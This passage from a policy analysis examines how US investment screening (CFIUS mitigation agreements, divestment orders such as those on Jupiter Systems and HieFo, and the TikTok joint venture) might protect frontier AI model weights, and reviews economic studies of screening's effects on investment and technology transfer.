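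A licence needs only a private contract and an invoice. The fee goes into the lab's revenue along with payments from thousands of other customers, and nobody keeps a public register of licensees. A shared file may leave only an entry in a server log that the lab controls. An employee could tip off officials, but would first have to suspect a problem, and many such transfers are legal.

The share purchase in the example deal might lead officials to the licence, because they could ask what else the parties had signed. If the fund gave up its shares, it would also remove the record most likely to attract attention. An investor hidden behind a fund is harder to find than a direct share purchase but easier to find than a licence alone, because a database will usually show only the fund.

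### What a mitigation agreement requires

The mildest remedy is to let a deal stand under conditions. According to the CFIUS report, the committee adopted measures or conditions on 25 of the 207 notices in 2025, about 12%. In 15 of these cases, it cleared the deal after signing a mitigation agreement. National Law Review gives 15 as the number of deals with new conditions that year, while Mondaq gives 25.

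The rest consist of:

- two agreements covering deals that the parties abandoned;
- five letters imposing conditions until the parties had finished abandoning the deal;
- two sets of interim measures during a review;
- two presidential orders.

These add up to 26 with the 15 agreements, so one notice probably appears under two headings.

CFIUS publishes examples of the terms it used in 2025, without naming the companies. The table applies some of them to the lab in the example deal. The last column lists ways officials might discover a breach.

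| Term | What it could mean for the lab | What might reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing intellectual property and technical information | The lab sends no weights, source code or training methods to the fund or its affiliate | An audit of outgoing transfers |
| Access only for authorised people, on separate networks | Only named employees can open the weights | Access logs and interviews with staff |
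| Limits on communication with the investor | The observer gets board papers without technical details | The security officer's copies of the papers |
| Facilities and operations only in the United States | The lab runs its models on servers in the country | Inspection of the data centre |
| Approval before the investor gains shares or rights | The fund cannot turn its observer seat into a vote | Company reports |

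An agreement can also require the company to appoint a government-approved security officer, set up a security committee, and pay for independent audits. Companies must report actual or suspected violations themselves. Officials can visit, interview executives and ordinary employees, and test physical and digital access controls.

CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, and agencies made 40 site visits that year, so at most about one in six got a visit. National Law Review links the fall from 79 visits in 2024 to the policy of relying less on mitigation. But Mondaq reports 43 visits in 2023, so the 2024 figure may have been unusually high.

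This system depends heavily on the company's own staff and records. That is reasonable when a breach develops slowly, for example when a foreign parent gradually takes over decisions about suppliers. Protecting model weights is harder because a single transfer defeats the agreement, and an auditor who finds it in the logs three months later cannot reverse it. Logs also do not record what an engineer explains to a visitor in conversation.

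### Fines

Since December 2024, CFIUS has been able to fine a party that breaks a mitigation agreement up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. In the example deal, the limit would be $2 billion. A large lab would take such a fine seriously, but CFIUS rarely imposes fines. It issued four in 2023 by Mondaq's count and five in 2024 according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, and it reported none for 2025.

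CFIUS formally found twice in 2025 that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. It acknowledges that many breaches do not lead to a penalty. A fine may discourage future breaches, but it does not recover a copy of the technology that has already been transferred.

### The orders on Jupiter Systems and HieFo

If conditions are not enough and the parties will not abandon a deal, the president can order a sale. President Biden issued only two prohibitions during his term, according to Paul Weiss' *Order Requires Chinese Acquirer to Divest From US Technology Company*. One concerned property in Wyoming and the other a steelmaker. President Trump then issued two orders against the owners of technology businesses within six months.

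The first, on 8 July 2025, concerned Jupiter Systems, a maker of video equipment and software whose customers include the American military. Suirui, a Chinese company, had bought it in February 2020. CFIUS tried to negotiate terms, but the companies "did not meaningfully engage", according to the government's complaint, quoted in Yang's *DOJ Takes Action After Chinese Group Fails to Divest of US Company*. CFIUS opened a formal review in April 2025, decided that conditions would no longer be enough, and asked the companies to give up the deal, but they declined.

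*Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, gave Suirui 120 days to divest Jupiter, including its intellectual property, non-public source code and customer contracts. It immediately barred Suirui from Jupiter's code, computer systems and American premises, and let CFIUS vet any buyer.

Suirui did not comply. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Six days after that date, the department filed the first lawsuit to enforce such an order, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Takes Unprecedented Action to Enforce CFIUS Divestment Order* (2026). In May, more than six years after the purchase, a federal court put Jupiter into receivership, meaning that a court-appointed person takes charge of the company. This was also a first, according to The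 Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026).

The second order, on 2 January 2026, gave HieFo 180 days to dispose of the chip business it had bought from Emcore. The Treasury said it was concerned about access to Emcore's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and that chip supplies might be diverted from the United States. In March the American chip company Semtech bought all of HieFo for about $34 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semtech Acquires HieFo Corporation to Fuel Next-Gen AI Data Center Growth* (2026).

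### How an owner certifies deletion

The Jupiter order and the Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* (2026) deal with copies in nearly the same way. Under both, the owner must certify in writing that it and its affiliates have destroyed or transferred all the intellectual property they must give up, including copies. Until then, it must certify every week that it is complying. CFIUS can order an audit at no cost to itself and has 90 days after the final certificate to finish its checks.

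The right to enter premises and inspect computers covers only sites in the United States. To check for a copy of Jupiter's code on a server in Beijing, CFIUS would have to rely on Suirui's certificate and on an audit that Suirui cooperated with. The Jupiter order also lets Suirui keep most assets that Jupiter's Hong Kong and Shenzhen subsidiaries acquired or created after the purchase, and some of those assets may build on know-how Jupiter had in 2020.

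A Jupiter representative told AVNetwork that Suirui had made a purely financial investment and never had Jupiter's intellectual property (*Suirui International Required to Divest 2020 Acquisition of Jupiter Systems*). If so, Suirui had little to delete. But Jupiter had reason to reassure its military customers, and no independent check of the claim appears to be public.

Deletion would have achieved even less at HieFo. One of its founders had been Emcore's vice-president of engineering, according to The Straits Times' *Trump blocks chips deal, cites security, China-related concerns*. HieFo had also rehired Emcore's key scientists, engineers and operators, according to Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*. The order let HieFo's staff keep working with the technology and shut out everyone else. The sale to Semtech probably did more to protect the know-how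 than deletion could have, because Semtech plans to invest in the employees and the California site.

The change of ownership at HieFo is documented, but neither CFIUS nor the companies appear to have published evidence that anyone destroyed the copies. At Jupiter, even the sale was unfinished when the court intervened.

### TikTok and its algorithm

TikTok is the best-known attempt to separate a business from its algorithm. That algorithm is a recommendation system that chooses each user's next video, not a frontier model. American officials' concern also differed from the one in the example deal. They feared that Beijing could obtain data on Americans or influence what they watched, so the case shows more about separating an algorithm from a business than about keeping it secret.

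An April 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell its American assets by the following January or face a ban. It also barred the sold business from a continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation in running the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump chose not to enforce it while negotiations continued.

On 22 January 2026 ByteDance completed a U.S. joint venture for TikTok instead of a full sale. *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026), a Reuters report in Korea JoongAng Daily, says American and other investors hold 80.1%. This includes 15% each for the cloud company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati investor that also owns shares in three American labs. ByteDance holds the other 19.9%, which is the most the law allows, according to The Straits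 Times' *A TikTok deal, finally*.

| Part of the American business | Who has it | How this is known |
|---|---|---|
| User data | The venture, in Oracle's American cloud | TikTok's announcement |
| The underlying algorithm | Apparently ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture | Analysts' reading; terms unpublished |
| Retraining, testing and updates | The venture, using American user data | TikTok's announcement |
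| Advertising and e-commerce | A division wholly owned by ByteDance | Unnamed sources, September 2025 |

A licence suited both governments. China has restricted exports of recommendation algorithms since 2020, so an outright sale would have needed Beijing's consent. The American side got an algorithm that it could adjust and monitor. A senior American official said in September 2025 that the American copy would be inspected, tested and continuously monitored, according to Reporter.gr's *Oracle*. TikTok also promised source-code reviews and outside security audits, according to Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了* (2026).

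Whether retraining removes ByteDance's influence depends on how the venture does it. If engineers keep the existing system and adjust it with American data, it may retain behaviour it learned under ByteDance. If they train a new system from scratch, that behaviour should disappear, although any rules that ByteDance's programmers wrote into the code would remain until someone removed them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, point out that the licence might forbid the venture to remove content controls that Chinese law requires. They want the venture to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers test the platform.

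According to MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains*, Politico found in October 2026 that American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features and moderation, and still used ByteDance's messaging tool. Politico presented no evidence that Chinese authorities were reading American users' data or steering the recommendations. But the law was meant partly to end the companies' operational relationship, and the findings make it doubtful that this has happened.

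Government lawyers had already concluded in July that officials could use TikTok on government devices again, despite a separate ban on apps from companies that ByteDance owns. Masnick, Bode and Gellis criticize the decision in *Bytedance stories*, noting that ByteDance still holds its 19.9% stake and that users never had to change apps.

A frontier lab would be easier to separate than TikTok in one respect, because many of its customers could switch to another model, while TikTok's users want the same videos and creators. But a venture that runs a licensed model depends in the same way on the licensor for new versions. It must either trust or inspect each update, or stop taking updates and fall behind.

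### Ownership comes back, secrets may not

A forced sale can end a foreign owner's control. That mattered a lot in Jupiter's case, because the judge was concerned partly that someone might introduce vulnerabilities into equipment used by the military, and a former owner has far fewer chances to do so. A sale also stops the flow of new technology to the former owner and ends its right to use existing technology. It does not remove what the owner has already copied or learned. After Meta and Manus separated, for example, Meta's engineers could still remember how Manus worked.

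A copy of a lab's best model may be ordinary a year later, when competitors have caught up and the lab has released something better. That is a good reason not to spend years chasing old weights. But a buyer who held the copy from the first day could use it while it was valuable, at the original owner's expense, and that period is long if officials take 20 months to act, as with HieFo, or more than five years, as with Jupiter. Training methods and skilled staff also keep their value longer than any one set of weights, and a model that can find flaws in software remains dangerous to systems that nobody has updated.

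Staged access is a better answer. The lab could sell the shares at once but give the affiliate only hosted access to the model until CFIUS clears the deal, and hand over the weights later, or never. CFIUS normally responds to a filing within 45 or 90 days, so the affiliate would usually go without the weights for three months at most. CFIUS can require such an arrangement while it reviews a case. In 2025 it imposed interim measures on two notices and negotiated them on a third. But officials can delay only the deals they know about, so access in unfiled deals would be staged only if the parties wrote that into their own contract.

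The threat of reversal might persuade them to do that, or to file. Paul Weiss stresses that the government can find and unwind unfiled deals, and that presidents are ordering sales more often. For a state fund with dozens of American holdings, a forced sale would be embarrassing and could make every later filing harder. But a forced seller can still get a high price. Semtech paid more than eleven times what HieFo had paid for Emcore's business two years earlier, although Semtech's price covered all of HieFo, and how much HieFo's owners had invested in between is not public.

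The threat of a forced sale is weakest against a buyer who wanted the technology all along. If the fund in the example deal had to sell its 4%, it would probably recover most of its $2 billion, and its affiliate might still have the model. The lab has more to fear because it remains within reach of American courts and could face a fine as large as the deal if it broke an agreement. The lab also decides whether to send the weights before anyone has reviewed the buyer.

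## Measured effects on investment and on technology transfer

An investment rule can redirect money without changing who obtains the technology, or restrict access to the technology without redirecting money, as when officials approve a stake on condition that the investor never sees the source code. Economists have estimated the effects on investment in the United States and Europe. Evidence on technology transfer is more limited and comes mostly from patents. None of these studies examines frontier AI developers separately, so applying their results to labs relies on analogy with other start-ups.

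### Chinese venture capital after the 2018 CFIUS reform

When Congress extended CFIUS review to minority stakes in 2018, the duty to file at first covered only critical technologies in 27 listed industries, so researchers could use other industries as a comparison group. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) summarises a study by Paine that makes this comparison for American start-ups. After the reform, Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries, relative to the others. The total number of start-ups that raised venture money in the affected industries fell by 10%.

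The loss of Chinese money explains only part of the 10% fall. Chinese investors had taken part in about 10% of funding rounds in these industries, so losing 39% of those rounds would have reduced the total by about 4%. American firms that had previously invested alongside Chinese ones also cut their investment in American start-ups, by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. The firms with the most Chinese partnerships made the largest cuts.

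The main weakness is that the trade war between the United States and China began in the same year as the reform. It probably worried investors most in the sensitive industries that the reform affected, so comparing them with less sensitive industries does not remove its effect. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from biotechnology, where a Chinese investor can help a company run trials and sell drugs in China. American AI labs may have less to lose from a drop in Chinese investment.

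Two smaller studies examine acquisitions. Howe's undergraduate thesis, *Selective Scrutiny* (2025), finds that Chinese purchases of American technology companies fell sharply after the reform, while purchases from allied countries held steady or rose. *Are Chinese Acquirers Discriminated against in Cross-border Mergers and Acquisitions?*, by Chen, Li and Wang, finds that CFIUS treated Chinese buyers unfairly and deterred later deals. They had to build their sample from news reports and company announcements, so it omits cases that stayed confidential.

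### Fewer cross-border deals in Europe

*Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) matches a database of European venture deals with the dates on which each country began screening each of 35 kinds of sensitive activity, including AI. Its triple-difference design compares deals before and after screening began, in screened and unscreened sectors, and between pairs of countries with and without the new rules. It excludes deals from 2020 onward because the pandemic disrupted venture capital.

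The table converts their quarterly estimates into percentages. The ranges follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Cross-border deals in screened sectors | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −21% | −34% to −6% |
| Late-stage | −37% | −56% to −11% |
| Investors from OECD countries only | −18% | −33% to +2% |
| Late-stage, OECD investors only | −36% | −56% to −9% |
| At least one investor from outside the OECD | −59% | −82% to −5% |

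Eichenauer and colleagues estimate that, without screening, Europe would have had about 2,000 more cross-border deals in these sectors between 2007 and 2022, on top of the roughly 7,200 that took place. The 2,000 figure is less certain than the percentages because it applies an estimate from before 2020 to later years, when the number of screened combinations of sector and country quadrupled.

They attribute most of the loss to legal costs and uncertainty, because governments block only about 1% of the deals they screen. One of their examples is Playbrush, a Viennese maker of electronic toothbrushes for children, whose sale to the Japanese company Sunstar went through screening. Their inference is plausible but uncertain, because a screening law that works well discourages dangerous buyers from making an offer, and those buyers never appear among the blocked deals. They acknowledge that the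 study cannot separate this deterrence from wasted cost. The study also does not estimate effects for individual sectors, so it has no figure for AI.

### American money in Chinese AI companies

The available breakdown of American investment in Chinese AI companies predates the U.S. outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* cites a Georgetown University brief that found more than 90% of the investment came at the venture stage.

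Treasury's count of about 100 notices for chips and AI together is still the clearest official figure for the period since then. It gives no dollar value and leaves out purchases of listed shares, deals in companies below the computing threshold, and deals that investors abandoned because the rule prohibited them.

Counting notices also underestimates the work of complying. Many other investors and their lawyers have consulted the US Treasury about the programme, and officials have answered more than 50 frequently asked questions.

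The number of notices would be an even worse guide to the cost of Treasury's proposed AI ban, because that cost would be mainly investments that never happen. If half of the roughly 57 notices a year concern AI, the ban would stop about 28 investments a year that investors now report lawfully. It would also stop deals below today's notice threshold, which the count leaves out. The benefit of preventing an American fund from helping a lab that later builds military software has no market price.

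### Other reasons for money to leave

American venture investment fell by 41% from its 2021 peak to $209 billion in 2024, according to *Venture Capital and Advanced Technologies Drive US Employment* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF. A study that compared 2021 with 2024 without accounting for this decline would wrongly attribute much of it to screening.

The Chinese market fell even faster. Slides by the Harvard economist Josh Lerner, based on PitchBook data, show 990 new Chinese venture funds in 2021 and 349 in 2022. Returns were negative or close to zero from early 2021 to late 2023. Investors therefore had good reason to leave before the outbound rule existed. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) found that the trade war also led independent Chinese venture funds to invest less in the industries most exposed to it, partly because they expected fewer successful exits,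 while government funds kept investing at the same rate.

Two other changes affected AI in particular. American chip controls, in force since October 2022, made some Chinese labs less attractive to any investor, because a lab that cannot buy advanced chips may struggle to grow. In April 2026 Chinese regulators reportedly told some technology companies to seek permission before taking American money.

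A better study of the outbound rule would compare American and European investors in the same Chinese AI start-ups. The venture slump and the chip controls hurt a start-up regardless of who owns it, so they should reduce European investment too. The study would then compare start-ups whose systems were trained with more than 10²³ operations to those below that level, at which Americans must notify Treasury of an investment even if the system has no sensitive use.

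Suppose American deals fall from 20 to 6 above the threshold and from 40 to 30 below it, while European deals fall from 10 to 7 above it and from 20 to 14 below it. American deals have fallen to 30% of their earlier number above the threshold and 75% below it, a ratio of 0.4. European deals have fallen to 70% on both sides, a ratio of 1. The study would then attribute a 60% fall in American deals above the threshold to the rule.

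The baseline would have to predate August 2023, when the executive order behind the rule gave investors advance notice of it. The data should end before April 2026, because the reported Chinese instructions applied to American money and named large labs, which are probably above the threshold. Governments may already have part of the data, since Treasury holds the American notices and the European Commission has asked member countries to review AI deals back to 2021. Figures for training computation are harder to obtain because many start-ups keep them private. The opportunity for this study is temporary, since the proposed ban would remove the threshold.

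### What patents show about foreign stakes

*Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of whether investors learn from start-ups. It traces investments in American start-ups by 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries between 1976 and 2015.

For example, if a Japanese company invested in an American start-up that patented in one technology class, the researchers looked for a second class in which no Japanese company had made such an investment but Japan had a similar record of patents and citations over the previous five years. They then compared Japanese patenting in the two classes for five years before and after the deal, using only American patents so that differences between national patent systems would not distort the result.

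After the investment, patenting in the start-up's class rose by about 19% relative to the matched class, and citations of patents in that class rose by about 37% (converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients of 0.171 and 0.313). For Chinese investors, the rise in patents was about 49%, though this estimate is based on a small number of recent deals. The effect was also larger in fields that draw heavily on academic research. The chance that an investor cited patents of the start-up it had invested in roughly doubled, from about 4% to 8% in a given year.

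Companies do not choose investments at random, which weakens the causal claim. A manufacturer planning to enter a field might buy a stake and start patenting for the same reason, without learning anything from the start-up. Akcigit and colleagues found no difference between the matched classes before the deals, and got similar results when they compared the same class across countries. These checks make coincidence less likely, but they still call their results suggestive. Paine and colleagues also describe a study by Bian, Meier and Xu that used investment treaties as an outside influence on investment. After two countries signed a treaty, companies in the investing country adopted and cited more of the other country's inventions.

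*Fencing off Silicon Valley* uses data that end three years before the CFIUS reform, so it cannot show whether restricting foreign stakes stops technology transfer. Paine's work on biotechnology comes closer to testing this. Before the reform, when an American start-up made progress on a therapy, Chinese start-ups working on similar therapies with the same investor tended to progress too. Afterwards that link weakened, and the Chinese companies fell further behind. This fits the claim that screening slowed the transfer of knowledge. But American start-ups also lost funding in those years, and the Chinese companies may have lagged for reasons unrelated to what their investors could learn.

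### Transfers that leave no record

Paine could track drug development because companies pass through recognised stages on the way to approval. AI labs have no equivalent public record that would show a model had been copied. Patents are a poor substitute because they require publishing the invention, and weights and training recipes are valuable largely because nobody else has them. Even among venture-backed companies of all kinds, Akcigit and colleagues could match only about 29% to any patent. They argue correctly that software patenting has become common, but that does not make patents useful for tracking model weights.

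Copying a model would be more likely to lead to a better product than to a new patent. One case in the paper shows how such a transfer might come to light. Skyline Software Systems, a Virginia company that makes 3D mapping software and has had US Army funding, received investment from a Chinese company in 2013. The Chinese company now displays Skyline's technology on its website under the heading "military and national defense". The website reveals the relationship, which a patent search would not, but it does not establish whether the investor got source code, a licence or just a product to resell.

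Patent citations can also exaggerate how much an investor learned from a start-up. Patents are public, so an investor that starts reading the start-up's patents more closely will cite them more often, even if it has seen no confidential information.

The effect of screening on frontier AI developers is also hard to measure because there are few cases. News reports and company announcements identify about ten foreign stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If, for example, each stake had a 10% chance of leading to a serious leak without screening and a 5% chance with it, the chance of no serious leaks would be about 35% without screening (0.9¹⁰) and 60% with it (0.95¹⁰). Even if every leak became public, the absence of serious leaks would be weak evidence that screening worked.

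Regulators could learn more by recording what investors access than by waiting to see the results. A lab could log each copy of its weights and each technical document that an investor's representative opens. Officials could then compare investors whose agreements limit access with those whose agreements do not, before any harm was visible. The logs would measure opportunities to learn, but they would not capture what engineers say in conversation.

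### Dearer capital, and what investors bring with it

The argument that screening mainly raises the cost of capital for allied start-ups rests on the European and American results above. In Europe, late-stage deals by OECD investors fell by about 36%, and late-stage companies need the largest sums. Start-ups that cannot raise money at home may have no good alternative to foreign investors. Kateeva, an American maker of display-printing equipment, struggled to finance its factory work domestically and raised $88 million in 2016 in a round led by Chinese investors. Its founders and senior engineers later left, and its manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Screening might have kept the technology in America, but it might also have caused the company to run out of money.

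The fall in European deals was much larger for investors from outside the OECD, who worry governments most, and the fall for OECD investors as a whole was not clearly different from zero. These studies count deals and do not measure what start-ups paid for capital. Screening probably burdens small companies most, because a few months' delay or a lawyer's bill can decide whether their funding round closes. Frontier labs have continued to raise billions from foreign state funds.

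The opposing argument, which also underlies the outbound rule, is that investors bring contacts and expertise as well as money. The Georgetown brief supports this only indirectly. Venture-stage investors have more opportunity to offer introductions and advice, but the stage of a deal does not show whether that help mattered. There is better evidence that an investor's network can change what a company does, since American biotechnology companies with Chinese investors were 22% more likely to register drug trials in China. Eichenauer and colleagues also cite a study of 761 European technology companies in which those with both foreign and domestic venture investors outperformed those with only one kind, though stronger companies may simply attract both.

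If Chinese government funds keep investing when private funds retreat, as they did during the trade war, the outbound rule may do little to reduce Chinese labs' funding. Its benefit would then depend on cutting off investors' introductions and management advice, which are harder to replace than money. Nobody has directly measured how these affect AI developers.

Akcigit and colleagues model both the economic gains from foreign capital and the security cost of lost knowledge. Under their main assumptions, the best American policy would cut barriers to foreign corporate investors by 52%. If the assumed security cost rises to 2.3% of GDP, a figure based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence, the best policy is to raise barriers. The result therefore depends on that assumption. The model also implies that companies in countries further behind have more to gain from a stake. By that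 logic, a Gulf state with no frontier lab could learn more from an American developer than a Chinese lab already close to the frontier could, provided the Gulf state had the engineers and chips to use what it learned.
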